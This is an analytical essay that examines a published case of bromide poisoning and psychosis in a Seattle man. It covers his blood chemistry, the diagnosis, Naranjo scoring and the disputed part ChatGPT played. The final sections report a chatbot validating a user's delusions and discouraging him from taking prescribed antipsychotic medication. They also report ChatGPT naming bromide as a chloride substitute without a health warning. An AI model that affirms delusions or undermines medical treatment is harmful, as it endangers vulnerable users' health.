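At the slowest rate, he would have gone home with about 500 mg/L in his blood, the lowest of the published toxic thresholds. Some people might still be ill at that level. *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide* mentions reports of bromism at 40 mg/L, though the Dutch volunteers stayed well at higher levels. At the fastest rate, he would have had about 13 mg/L, less than twice the top of the reference range.

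His other blood results make the slowest rate unlikely. The doctors write that his chloride and anion gap gradually returned to normal over the three weeks. If his blood had still contained 505 mg/L of bromide, both results should have been abnormal, with a chloride reading of about 114 to 120 mmol/L from the same electrode and an anion gap between −4 and +2. These estimates assume that his sodium was unchanged, his bicarbonate had fallen to 25, and his true gap was between 4 and 12.

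However, normal results do not prove that his bromide had fallen to 13 mg/L. If his true gap was 12, his bromide could have been as high as about 200 mg/L with a chloride of 108 and a gap of 8, both just within the normal range. A fall from 1,700 to 200 mg/L in three weeks means a half-life of about seven days. If his true gap was 16, the limit would be about 360 mg/L and the half-life about nine days. His results therefore suggest that bromide left his body faster than it does without treatment, but they can't show whether the half-life was three days or six.

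*A case report of elevated bromide levels from pyridostigmine bromide* describes a 37-year-old man who became acutely agitated while taking pyridostigmine bromide for a muscle disease. Although his bromide was raised, his chloride was barely above normal at 109 mEq/L, and his anion gap was low but still positive at 2.

A single half-life for the whole stay is also unrealistic, because the man probably received most of his saline in the first days, before he moved to the psychiatric ward. If the half-life was three days for the first five days and 12 days for the next 16, about 210 mg/L would have remained. That level would be roughly compatible with normal blood results and well below the toxic thresholds. A second bromide test near discharge would have shown the actual level.

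### Discharge and two weeks without medication

The doctors tapered him off risperidone, lowering the dose in steps, before he left the hospital. This let them check whether the psychosis returned while he was still there. They do not say when the taper began or how many days he stayed after his last dose.

At a "check-in" two weeks after discharge, he was still stable and taking no medication. The case report has no details of how the doctors assessed him, and the check-in could have been anything from a clinic visit to a phone call. Almost all the risperidone would have left his body by then, so it was no longer suppressing symptoms.

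Two weeks is a short follow-up for psychosis, because people with schizophrenia who stop an antipsychotic often stay well for weeks or months before they relapse. Two weeks was also too soon to tell whether he would keep to a safer diet. The case report does not say what he was eating by then, whether he still had any sodium bromide at home, or whether his vitamin levels had recovered.

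## How well bromide explains the psychosis and the other findings

Bromide clearly explains the false chloride reading, but its role in the psychosis is less certain. The man was malnourished, with very low phosphate and high carbon dioxide in his blood, and each of these can affect the mind. He also took an antipsychotic during the weeks he was recovering.

### Psychosis, delirium or a primary psychotic illness

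The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5, distinguishes psychosis caused by a substance from delirium and from primary psychotic illnesses such as schizophrenia. PsychDB's *Substance/Medication-Induced Psychotic Disorder* lists the criteria for substance-induced psychosis, which includes psychosis caused by toxins. The patient must have delusions or hallucinations that began during or soon after exposure to a substance that can cause them, and that cause significant distress or impairment. These symptoms must not be better explained by an independent psychotic disorder or occur only during delirium.

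The man meets most of these criteria. Signs of an independent disorder would include earlier episodes, or symptoms that began before the exposure or lasted about a month after severe intoxication ended. He had no psychiatric history, improved within three weeks and was still well two weeks after discharge. But the body of *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* does not state when he first suspected his neighbour.

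It is also unclear whether he was delirious. DSM-5's criteria for delirium, reprinted in *Validation of the 4AT tool for delirium assessment in specialist palliative care*, require disturbed attention and awareness and another cognitive problem, such as poor memory or disorientation. The case report mentions no test of attention, such as reciting the months backwards, and does not describe his orientation or memory, or whether his symptoms fluctuated. His neurological examination was normal on arrival, but a delirious patient can seem well one hour and confused the next.

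His hallucinations and delusions are inconclusive, because both occur in delirium. In *Clinical Approaches to Late-Onset Psychosis*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022) report visual hallucinations in 27 per cent of delirious patients, auditory hallucinations in 12.4 per cent and delusions in 25.6 per cent. *Advances in the Diagnosis and Management of Psychotic Symptoms in Neurodegenerative Diseases* reports hallucinations in 40 to 70 per cent of delirious patients and notes that their delusions are often persecutory.

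On admission he could explain his diet and how he prepared his water, and he had a specific belief about a specific person. Both details count against delirium, which Paparrigopoulos, Mellos and Tzagarakis (2026), in *Substance Use Disorders and the Psychosis Spectrum*, associate more with disorientation and misperceptions than with structured delusions. "Psychosis" is therefore a reasonable description, though he may have been delirious for part of the first few days. Either diagnosis is compatible with bromide as the cause.

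A primary psychotic illness explains his psychosis less well than bromide does. Schizophrenia usually begins in late adolescence or early adulthood, and DSM-5 requires signs of it for at least six months. Delusional disorder is more common in older people. According to *Clinical Trajectory of Late‐Onset Delusional Disorder Toward Evolving Dementia With Lewy Bodies*, it consists of delusions that last a month or more without the other features of schizophrenia, so his hallucinations fit it poorly. Brief psychotic disorder fits the course of his psychosis better, because it lasts less than a month and ends in full recovery. But doctors can diagnose it only if no substance or physical illness explains the episode.

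His age made a physical cause more likely from the start. Dissaux, Neyme and colleagues (2023), in *Psychosis Caused by a Somatic Condition*, estimate that physical disease causes at least 5 per cent of first psychotic episodes, most of which happen to young people. Kim and colleagues put the share at about 60 per cent when psychosis begins late in life, but that figure includes dementia, so it is only weak evidence for poisoning. They also list visual hallucinations and the absence of a psychiatric history among the features that should make doctors look for a physical cause, and both applied to him.

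### The argument for bromide

The argument that bromide caused his psychosis has five premises: he ate bromide before he became ill, the level in his blood was toxic, bromide can cause psychosis, his other symptoms fitted bromism, and he recovered after he stopped eating it.

The first premise depends partly on the patient's account, but the laboratory result supports it. A 70 kg man would have had to swallow about 63 g of sodium bromide to reach the patient's blood level with a single dose, and he would probably have vomited much of it. The patient must therefore have been eating it for some time, even if he misremembered the three months. The missing date of his first symptoms weakens the premise.

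The man's bromide level was toxic by every published threshold, but this shows only that bromide could have caused his symptoms, because levels predict symptoms poorly. Chegondi and Totapally call the correlation between the two uncertain, and influenza could also have explained their patient's symptoms. Biyajima, Satoh and colleagues (2022), in *Bromisoval-induced bromism with status epilepticus mimicking Wernicke's encephalopathy*, describe two women who had taken painkillers containing bromvalerylurea, the sedative that releases bromide. Their levels were 868 and 959 mg/L, little more than half the Seattle man's, yet both arrived with prolonged seizures, one in a coma and the other close to it. The sedative itself may have contributed to their symptoms.

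Some of the best evidence that bromide can cause psychosis comes from patients who recovered before antipsychotics existed. *The Abuse and Use of Bromides* summarizes an 1877 talk in which Seguin described a man who took potassium bromide for epilepsy for some months, in doses of 90 to 120 grains (about 6 to 8 g). He became violently manic, and the asylum's doctors thought he had general paralysis of the insane, a disease later traced to syphilis. He was well enough to go home 13 days after they stopped the bromide. Bromide has a half-life of 12 days, so nearly half of it would still have been in his body. Symptoms may therefore clear well before the bromide does. But epilepsy can also cause a temporary psychosis, and the summary does not specify what other "proper treatment" he received.

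The Seattle man's physical symptoms are weaker evidence. He described most of them only after he had improved, when his doctors already suspected bromism and may have asked about its typical signs. New facial acne at 60 is unusual and fits bromism well, although the case report does not record whether the doctors saw it. He reported slight unsteadiness, but his neurological examination on arrival was normal. Cherry angiomas are common at his age. Fatigue and insomnia have many causes, and insomnia is an odd effect for a sedative such as bromide. Staff did notice his thirst, but his fear of drinking the water they offered could also explain it.

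His recovery is hard to interpret because he took risperidone while the bromide was leaving his body. Keshavan explains in *Substance- or Medication-Induced Psychotic Disorder* that stopping the substance and giving an antipsychotic or a drug for anxiety works in most cases of substance-induced psychosis. But a primary psychosis can also respond quickly to an antipsychotic. *Rapid Resolution of Apophenic Psychosis With Low-Dose Olanzapine* reports this in a patient whose illness began after age 60. The fact that he stayed well for two weeks without risperidone is better evidence that bromide caused his psychosis than his improvement while taking the drug.

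Even if he had not recovered, bromide could still have been the cause. In one patient described by Biyajima and colleagues, dialysis lowered bromide from 868 to 25 mg/L, but she still had delusions and severe memory loss and moved to a psychiatric ward on day 45.

Withdrawal is unlikely to explain why the Seattle man's psychosis grew worse during his first day in hospital, when he had presumably stopped eating bromide. He was already delusional when he arrived, and even if bromide's half-life were only three days, he would have lost about a fifth of it in a day. The 19-year-old whom Watanabe and colleagues treated did begin to hallucinate about a week after he stopped taking bromvalerylurea, but that drug has a half-life of about two and a half hours, so it had left his body while the bromide remained.

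### Vitamin deficiencies

The man was short of vitamin B12 and folate, and Kim and colleagues recommend testing for both in late-onset psychosis. Cells need both vitamins to process homocysteine, an amino acid. Dissaux and colleagues describe inherited disorders in which this process fails even when the blood contains enough of both. These disorders can cause psychosis, often with visual hallucinations and sometimes with no other symptoms. An ordinary dietary deficiency affects the same chemistry, although it is a different illness.

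B12 deficiency could also explain his unsteadiness, because it can damage the parts of the spinal cord that carry signals about body position. His fatigue could have come from any of his deficiencies, including the lack of vitamin C.

The timing fits B12 deficiency less well. The liver usually stores enough B12 for years, so three months of an unusual diet would not have exhausted it. His deficiency probably developed over a much longer period, whereas his psychosis seems to have been recent. The deficiency may have made him more vulnerable to psychosis without causing it by itself. The case report gives neither his vitamin levels nor his vitamin treatment, so readers cannot tell whether he recovered as the deficiencies were corrected. Nahas's 2026 article in Live Science does not mention the deficiencies.

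Severe thiamine (vitamin B1) deficiency, which the case report does not discuss, causes Wernicke's encephalopathy, with confusion, abnormal eye movements and unsteadiness. Biyajima and colleagues consider this the most important condition to distinguish from bromism. They first suspected it in both their patients, whose thiamine levels turned out to be normal. The Seattle man was at risk because he was malnourished, but his normal neurological examination makes it unlikely.

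### Carbon dioxide and bicarbonate

The man's venous blood had a pH of 7.35, a carbon dioxide pressure of 64 mm Hg and a bicarbonate of 35 mEq/L. Typical values in arterial blood are 7.40, 40 and 24. Carbon dioxide makes blood more acidic and bicarbonate makes it less so, and the pH depends on the ratio between them:

pH = 6.1 + log₁₀(35 / (0.03 × 64)) ≈ 7.36

Respiratory acidosis occurs when the lungs remove too little carbon dioxide, and metabolic alkalosis occurs when bicarbonate rises for a reason other than breathing. The body partly compensates for the first by retaining bicarbonate in the kidneys over several days, and for the second by slowing breathing. Doctors use rules of thumb to predict how far this compensation should go. The table shows these rules applied to the man's results.

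| Disorder | Carbon dioxide (mm Hg) | Bicarbonate (mEq/L) | pH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolic alkalosis alone | about 48 | 35 | 7.49 |
| New respiratory acidosis alone | 64 | about 26 | 7.23 |
| Long-standing respiratory acidosis alone | 64 | 32–34 | 7.32–7.35 |
| The man's results | 64 | 35 | 7.35 |

His doctors concluded that he had both a metabolic alkalosis and a respiratory acidosis. A metabolic alkalosis alone would not have raised his carbon dioxide to 64, and a new respiratory acidosis alone would not have raised his bicarbonate to 35. But a long-standing respiratory acidosis would nearly explain both values by itself, so the main evidence for a separate metabolic alkalosis is his lack of chloride.

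The kidneys get rid of surplus bicarbonate partly by exchanging it for chloride in the fluid that becomes urine, so they retain bicarbonate when the body is short of chloride. Vomiting or diuretics usually cause such a shortage, but the case report mentions neither. Diet alone rarely causes one, because healthy kidneys conserve chloride well. But bromide competes with chloride for reabsorption, so the man may have been losing chloride in his urine while eating very little of it. Bromide by itself need not cause alkalosis, as Chegondi and Totapally's patient had a normal bicarbonate level of 22 to 26 mEq/L throughout.

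The doctors could not explain the respiratory acidosis. Very low phosphate may have weakened his breathing muscles. Bromide could have slowed his breathing, since Biyajima and colleagues list respiratory depression among the effects of acute poisoning. However, he was awake and agitated, and his vital signs were normal.

The acidosis may also have been milder than it looked. Venous blood usually has a carbon dioxide pressure about 6 mm Hg higher than arterial blood. The oxygen pressure in his sample was 23 mm Hg, which is low even for a vein, so the blood had probably picked up more carbon dioxide than usual from the tissues. If his arterial carbon dioxide pressure was nearer 50 mm Hg, a metabolic alkalosis with normal compensation could explain all the results. An arterial sample would have settled this, but the case report does not mention one.

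Carbon dioxide is a poor explanation for the psychosis. High levels can cause confusion, but they typically make people drowsy, especially when they rise quickly and the blood's pH falls. The man's pH was close to normal.

### Low phosphate and refeeding

Severe phosphate deficiency can cause confusion and even delirium, because brain cells need phosphate to store and use energy. The man's level was below 1 mg/dL, so the deficiency could have contributed to his symptoms in the first days. But he was presumably still psychotic after his doctors had replaced his electrolytes, because he then moved to the psychiatric ward. Doctors can usually correct phosphate within days, whereas his psychosis improved over three weeks.

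The doctors' explanation for the low phosphate, refeeding syndrome, is plausible but incomplete. A starved person's blood phosphate can stay near normal until carbohydrate triggers the release of insulin, which moves phosphate into cells. The level usually falls within the first few days of eating again.

Eating more could explain the low phosphate in the man's first blood test only if he had started before he arrived at the hospital, and the case report does not say that he did. He may instead have absorbed too little phosphate for a long time, possibly because he lacked vitamin D, which helps the gut absorb it. His doctors did not test his vitamin D. His phosphate may then have fallen further once he ate in hospital, but the case report gives only the first result. Either way, his restrictive diet explains the low phosphate better than bromide does.

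### Earlier paranoia or orthorexia

Packer, writing in Psychiatric Times, suggests that the man may have had undiagnosed paranoid tendencies before he ate bromide, or at least orthorexia, an unhealthy preoccupation with eating only "pure" or healthy food. Packer bases this on the claim that the man feared contaminated water. The case report does not support that claim, since some people distil water for taste or general health.

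Orthorexia is plausible even without that claim, because the man's diet was restrictive enough to leave him short of several vitamins and he was willing to experiment on himself to remove one more ingredient. Orthorexia would explain why he ate sodium bromide but not why he had auditory and visual hallucinations, so he could have had both orthorexia and bromism. Packer agrees that a person can develop bromism without an earlier psychiatric condition.

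Earlier paranoia would be a more serious alternative explanation, because the psychosis could then have begun before the bromide and perhaps even inspired the diet. Keshavan advises doctors to look for earlier mental symptoms before they blame a psychosis entirely on a substance. According to the case report, the man had no psychiatric history, but someone can be suspicious for years without seeing a psychiatrist. The report includes no account from relatives or friends and no information about whether psychosis ran in his family. His recovery makes a long-standing delusional illness less likely, though two weeks without medication is too short to rule out a milder tendency to paranoia.

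### Scoring the case on the Naranjo scale

Doctors often use a questionnaire to judge whether a drug caused a patient's reaction. *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981) sets out ten questions with points for each answer. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The case report gives no Naranjo score. The scoring below treats sodium bromide as the drug and psychosis as the reaction, and follows the instructions in LiverTox, a US government reference on drug-induced liver injury.

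| Question | Answer for this case | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do earlier conclusive reports describe the reaction? | Yes | +1 |
| 2. Did it begin after the exposure? | Yes, by his account | +2 |
| 3. Did it improve after the exposure stopped? | Yes, but he also took risperidone | +1 |
| 4. Did it return on re-exposure? | No re-exposure reported | 0 |
| 5. Could another cause alone have produced it? | Uncertain | 0 |
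| 6. Did it return with a placebo? | Does not apply | 0 |
| 7. Was the blood level toxic? | Yes | +1 |
| 8. Did its severity change with the dose? | Unknown | 0 |
| 9. Had he reacted similarly before? | No earlier reaction recorded | 0 |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm it? | Yes, hospital staff observed it | +1 |
| **Total** | **Probable** | **6** |

Question 5 is the most debatable, and Naranjo and colleagues found that their raters disagreed about it more than about any other question. "Uncertain" seems the best answer because the case report doesn't describe a full investigation of the alternatives. Someone who considers B12 deficiency a sufficient cause would subtract a point, and someone who thinks the doctors had excluded every alternative would add two. The total would then be 5 or 8, both of which are still "probable".

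The result is less certain if the answers to questions 2 and 3 also change. Under LiverTox's instructions, question 3 scores no point if the improvement came from a nonspecific treatment, and risperidone could count as one. Question 2 scores two points only if there is definitive evidence that the symptoms followed the exposure.

| Points given for timing and recovery | No other cause (+2) | Uncertain (0) | Another sufficient cause (−1) |
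|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions | 8, probable | 6, probable | 5, probable |
| Timing only | 7, probable | 5, probable | 4, possible |
| Neither question | 5, probable | 3, possible | 2, possible |

It seems better to score question 4 as 0, although LiverTox allows a "yes" when the link is well known and re-exposure would be unethical. A "yes" would add two points and make the result "definite" if no other cause were possible, but it would largely give points for the same knowledge as question 1.

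The scale makes doctors' judgments more consistent. When Naranjo and colleagues had six raters judge 63 published cases, pairs of raters agreed on 41 to 57 per cent of cases without the scale and 83 to 92 per cent with it. The researchers acknowledged that raters could agree and still all be wrong.

The scale also fits this case imperfectly. Naranjo and colleagues designed it for reactions to drugs at normal doses, and their definition excludes accidental poisoning. The scale gives a toxic blood level only one point, the same as an earlier published report of the reaction, so it probably gives too little weight to the strongest evidence in this case.

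## What is known about ChatGPT's part

The blood test proved that the man had bromide in his body, but not why he had eaten it. The only evidence for why is his own account, which his doctors paraphrased, and a few later tests of how chatbots answer similar questions. News stories often combined four claims: that he consulted ChatGPT, that it named bromide as a substitute for chloride, that it recommended eating bromide, and that its answer caused the poisoning. The first two are probably true. Nobody has published any evidence for the third. Whether the fourth is true depends on what he would have done without the answer.

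### What the man remembered

The doctors write in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* that they had no access to the log of the man's conversation with ChatGPT. They don't explain why, although ChatGPT normally keeps conversations in a user's account until the user deletes them. They inferred from the dates alone that he used version 3.5 or 4.0, two models that could answer the same question quite differently.

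His account is still believable, because he described the salt replacement as his own experiment, inspired by his nutrition studies in college, whereas someone embarrassed about poisoning himself might have blamed the chatbot. But he may have got details wrong, since the conversation had taken place at least three months earlier and he was recovering from psychosis. He had also been reading about salt elsewhere and may have mixed up his sources.

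It is also plausible that ChatGPT named bromide, because bromide can replace chloride in many chemical reactions and some commercial products. In *Man Follows ChatGPT's Advice and Poisons Himself*, Al-Sibai mentions pool and hot tub cleaners that contain sodium bromide.

### Whether ChatGPT recommended eating it

The doctors write that the man had read about swapping chloride for bromide, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". It isn't clear whether the quoted words are the doctors' own comment or part of what he read. Lanese, writing in Live Science in 2025, took them as the doctors' comment. That seems the more natural reading, since people who had not seen the answer would write "likely". The Guardian's article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, treats them as part of what he read and says he ate bromide "despite" them. If the Guardian is right, the answer contained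 some sign that it was not about food, and he missed or ignored it.

The case report contains no claim that ChatGPT told him to eat bromide, but it doesn't rule this out, because nobody knows what he asked. The doctors write that he consulted ChatGPT while considering how to remove chloride from his diet, which describes his purpose but not necessarily the words he typed. If he asked only what can replace chloride, bromide was a reasonable answer to a chemistry question, but if he asked what to put on his food in place of table salt, it was a dangerous recommendation, even if ChatGPT never used the word "eat".

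### The doctors' own test

The doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. The reply included bromide and a remark that context matters. It contained no specific health warning, and it did not include a question about why they wanted to know, "as we presume a medical professional would do". The doctors did not publish the reply or say how many times they asked.

The doctors write that a medical expert would be highly unlikely to mention sodium bromide to a patient who wanted a substitute for table salt. This is surely right, but the comparison is a little unfair, because they do not report asking ChatGPT for a table salt substitute. A doctor in a clinic knows that the question concerns someone's body, but the question they report does not mention food. A chemistry teacher asked the same thing might well have named bromide without a warning too.

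Anyone can use ChatGPT, so its developers cannot assume that a person asking about chloride is a chemist. A chemist could have answered a short question about the purpose in a few seconds, and the question might have stopped this man.

The test makes his account more credible because it shows that one of the two likely versions could name bromide without a health warning. It is weak evidence of how often this happened. Even if only one reply in 20 included bromide, the doctors would have had a 5 per cent chance of getting it on their first attempt, and a better chance over several attempts.

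A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in its training text. In Fox 10 Phoenix's *ChatGPT dietary advice sends man to hospital with dangerous chemical poisoning*, Jacob Glanville, the head of a biotechnology company, suggests that the model rated sodium bromide highly because chemistry texts often list it as a replacement for sodium chloride. Harvey Castro, an emergency physician, similarly suggests that a model may repeat old or purely chemical information in the wrong context. These are plausible guesses, but neither Glanville nor Castro had seen the conversation. Glanville also assumes that the patient asked for an alternative to salt. The doctors' own question to ChatGPT was about chemistry, so the answer they got needs no such explanation.

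### What later tests can show

In August 2025, 404 Media put several questions about the two salts to ChatGPT. According to Al-Sibai, one of them was "what can chloride be replaced with?", almost the same as the doctors' question. The reply was that "you can often substitute it with other halide ions", with sodium bromide as an example. (Halides are the ions of chlorine's chemical family, which includes fluoride and iodide.)

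That reply also lacked a warning about bromide, but unlike the doctors' result, it was followed by a request for more context. VICE also mentions this request but complains that ChatGPT treated the salts as interchangeable. That complaint seems too harsh for the question Al-Sibai quotes, which did not mention eating. Like the doctors' test, this one supports the claim that ChatGPT named bromide but provides almost no evidence about whether it recommended bromide as food.

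It is also unclear which model 404 Media tested, because OpenAI released GPT-5 that same week and neither Al-Sibai nor VICE identifies the version.

In October 2026, Illingworth asked four chatbots "his question", meaning the man's, and five common health questions. The man's wording is unknown, so the question must be a reconstruction. None of the chatbots made the man's mistake. Illingworth judged their answers good and thought the remaining problem was what they left out.

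The result is encouraging, but four chatbots are a small sample. Suppose that each answered once and had the same chance, *p*, of naming bromide as a food. The chance of four good answers in a row is then

(1 − *p*)⁴

which is still about 5 per cent when *p* is 0.53. By the usual statistical standard, the test rules out only failure rates above roughly one in two. The true rate is presumably far lower, but showing that it is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 answers without a failure.

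Rare failures matter because so many people ask ChatGPT health questions. According to OpenAI figures cited in eMarketer's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 200 million people, send a health question each week. If one in a million of them received a dangerous answer, that would be about 200 people a week, although most would probably not act on it.

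None of these tests can show what ChatGPT told the man. OpenAI has replaced its models several times since that conversation. Even a single model can answer the same question differently each time, because the software normally picks words partly at random. Earlier messages also affect the reply, as the doctors point out. If the man had already been discussing industrial chemicals or his diet, he may have received an answer that nobody would get by asking the question in a new chat.

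Illingworth got good answers and 404 Media got a bad one, but neither result shows what the man read or whether he misremembered it. The doctors' test is the most relevant of the three because they used a model that he may have used. A better experiment would ask both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 several versions of the question, some mentioning food and some not, and repeat each one many times. That could show how likely each kind of answer was, but someone would still need the log to find out which one he received.

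### Whether the answer caused the poisoning

The man became ill from eating sodium bromide, and ChatGPT's part in that depends on whether he would have eaten it without the chatbot's answer. He seems to have decided to eliminate chloride first, and by his account he then got a possible replacement from ChatGPT.

Few people would think of sodium bromide on their own, and without ChatGPT's answer the man might have given up or eaten less salt. But he was determined, and anyone who looks for a chemical similar to chloride will soon come across bromide, which is next to chloride in the same chemical family. His studies may have taught him enough chemistry to find the swap sensible, but they evidently did not make clear to him that the body needs chloride or that bromide is toxic.

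He also had to find and buy the chemical. The case report does not mention him asking a doctor or looking up whether bromide was safe to eat, either of which could have revealed the danger. He noticed new acne and fatigue at some point, but apparently did not connect them with his experiment.

If the man remembers correctly, ChatGPT's answer probably contributed to his poisoning. He may not have been poisoned without it, but the answer was not enough on its own. The doctors word their claims about as strongly. They use "influenced by" in their paper's title and write that AI "can potentially contribute" to preventable harm. They also call ChatGPT a tool with much potential for connecting scientists with the public.

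Nobody knows whether the answer the man received contained a warning, so the argument that a missing warning caused the harm may not apply to his case. The argument is a reasonable criticism of the reply the doctors received.

### How the coverage went further

The man "had read" that bromide can replace chloride. In many retellings, this became advice from ChatGPT. In an August 2026 Live Science article, Nahas wrote that the chatbot suggested the man swap sodium chloride for sodium bromide, but did not mention that the doctors never saw the conversation. Lanese had reported that fact on the same site a year earlier.

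Nahas also changes the doctors' test. In his version, they wanted to see how ChatGPT would respond to "the same question" and asked about ways to remove chloride from the diet. The doctors could not have known whether their question was the same as the man's. They report asking what chloride can be replaced with, and their question does not mention diet. Adding diet is the most misleading of Nahas's changes because it turns an answer to a chemistry question into dietary advice. He also omits the remark in ChatGPT's reply that context matters.

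Nahas writes that the doctors urged clinicians to consider bromism because chatbots will recommend bromide. But the reasons the doctors give in the case report are that products containing bromide have become easier to buy online and that awareness of the risk has faded.

Other accounts make similar changes. Gizmodo's *Man Follows Diet Advice From ChatGPT, Ends Up With Psychosis* says the man was "apparently" told he could make the swap safely, but the case report contains no such assurance. BMJ's *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian or therapist* (2025) describes a "recommendation for sodium bromide" and, like Nahas, says the clinicians repeated his query. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026), an academic paper, opens by describing the man as "following advice from the AI chatbot".

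The AI Incident Database is more careful, saying that ChatGPT "allegedly" suggested bromide. But its entry adds "without safety warnings", which describes the doctors' own test of ChatGPT. Whether the man received any warnings is unknown. An automatic classifier also filed the case under false or misleading information. If ChatGPT told him only that bromide can replace chloride, the answer was chemically correct, and whether it was misleading depends on what he asked.

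Packer complains in Psychiatric Times that AI "stole the stage" from bromism, which psychiatrists may find more relevant. That seems fair, because the poisoning is better documented than the conversation with ChatGPT.

### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI told Fox News Digital in August 2025 that its terms exclude using ChatGPT to treat any health condition and that ChatGPT is no substitute for professional advice. It added that its safety teams were working on the risks and that it had trained its systems to encourage people to seek professional guidance. In the statement, which Fox 10 Phoenix printed, OpenAI neither confirmed nor disputed the man's account.

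Dobkin (2025), in *A man asked ChatGPT how to remove sodium chloride from his diet*, quotes OpenAI's rule against using the service for "the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". That rule fits the man's case imperfectly, because he had no diagnosed condition and was trying out a diet. A broader rule in OpenAI's separate terms of use, against relying on the output as "a sole source of truth", fits better. Both quotations date from August 2025, so the terms may have read differently when he used ChatGPT. The terms cover how users should treat answers, so they are not evidence of what any answer contained.

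OpenAI was also promoting ChatGPT for health questions at the time. Al-Sibai quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, calling GPT-5 "the best model ever for health". Claiming that the product is improving doesn't contradict the warning in OpenAI's terms against relying on it alone, but ordinary users are more likely to hear that claim than to read the terms.

When Nahas's article appeared in August 2026, Live Science was still waiting for a new comment. The article instead quotes OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare, under which users must "exercise independent professional judgment in decision-making about a patient". Those terms are for clinicians, so they have little relevance to a man choosing a replacement for table salt.

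OpenAI's response to a different case makes its general position in 2026 clearer. In July, Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening blood clot in the lungs. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice* (2026) quotes spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who told CBS News that "ChatGPT is not a doctor" and that people should never use it in place of medical care. According to eMarketer, OpenAI also told the New York Times that newer models are better at recognizing when someone needs professional care. Illingworth's results are consistent with that claim but include too few answers to test it.

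### How the case differs from "AI psychosis"

The man became psychotic after using ChatGPT, but the proposed mechanism, bromide poisoning, is quite different from that of "AI psychosis", an informal name for delusions that begin or get worse during heavy chatbot use. In AI psychosis, the chatbot is thought to affect the person's beliefs through conversation, for example by agreeing with delusions and elaborating on them.

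*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who came to an emergency department in England after a week of strange behaviour. The behaviour followed a recreational event where he took about 10 g of dried magic mushrooms, some liquid psilocybin (the mushrooms' active drug), ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He had slept about five hours in six nights. He believed his brain had been rewired and perfected, and he was having long, emotional conversations with ChatGPT-4o.

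He gave his doctors a transcript of his exchanges with ChatGPT. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, one reply was "You're not crazy… you might be a prototype for what's next." When he asked about mania, ChatGPT played down the possibility. Some of the advice was sensible, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. But ChatGPT also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic he had just been prescribed. He refused it and told staff that a chatbot's advice had influenced his decision.

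The hospital wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. He improved over the following weeks, and by the end he was taking no antipsychotic.

Even with the transcript, Shah and Morrin could not tell how much ChatGPT had contributed to his illness. They consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from it speculative. He had taken the drugs before the conversation in the transcript began, and lack of sleep can also bring on mania. There is better evidence that ChatGPT interfered with his treatment, because he gave its advice as a reason for refusing medication.

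In the Seattle case, the conversation with ChatGPT mattered only because it may have led the man to take bromide. He would have become just as ill had he found the idea in a chemistry book, and banning him from ChatGPT in hospital would not have lowered his bromide level. The case report does not connect his belief about his neighbour with anything a chatbot wrote, though it also does not record whether he kept using ChatGPT as he became ill. Shah and Morrin distinguish the two cases for a similar reason. Their patient's chatbot discussed his strange experiences with him at length and recast them as a spiritual awakening, an idea that became a large part of his delusions.

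Doctors rarely document psychosis linked to chatbot conversations. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a study of health records at a large American medical centre, reports such cases in 0.013 per cent of patients with a psychosis diagnosis, or about one in 7,700. The true share could be higher, because the study could count only cases in which a clinician had asked about chatbots or the patient had mentioned one, and someone had written it down.
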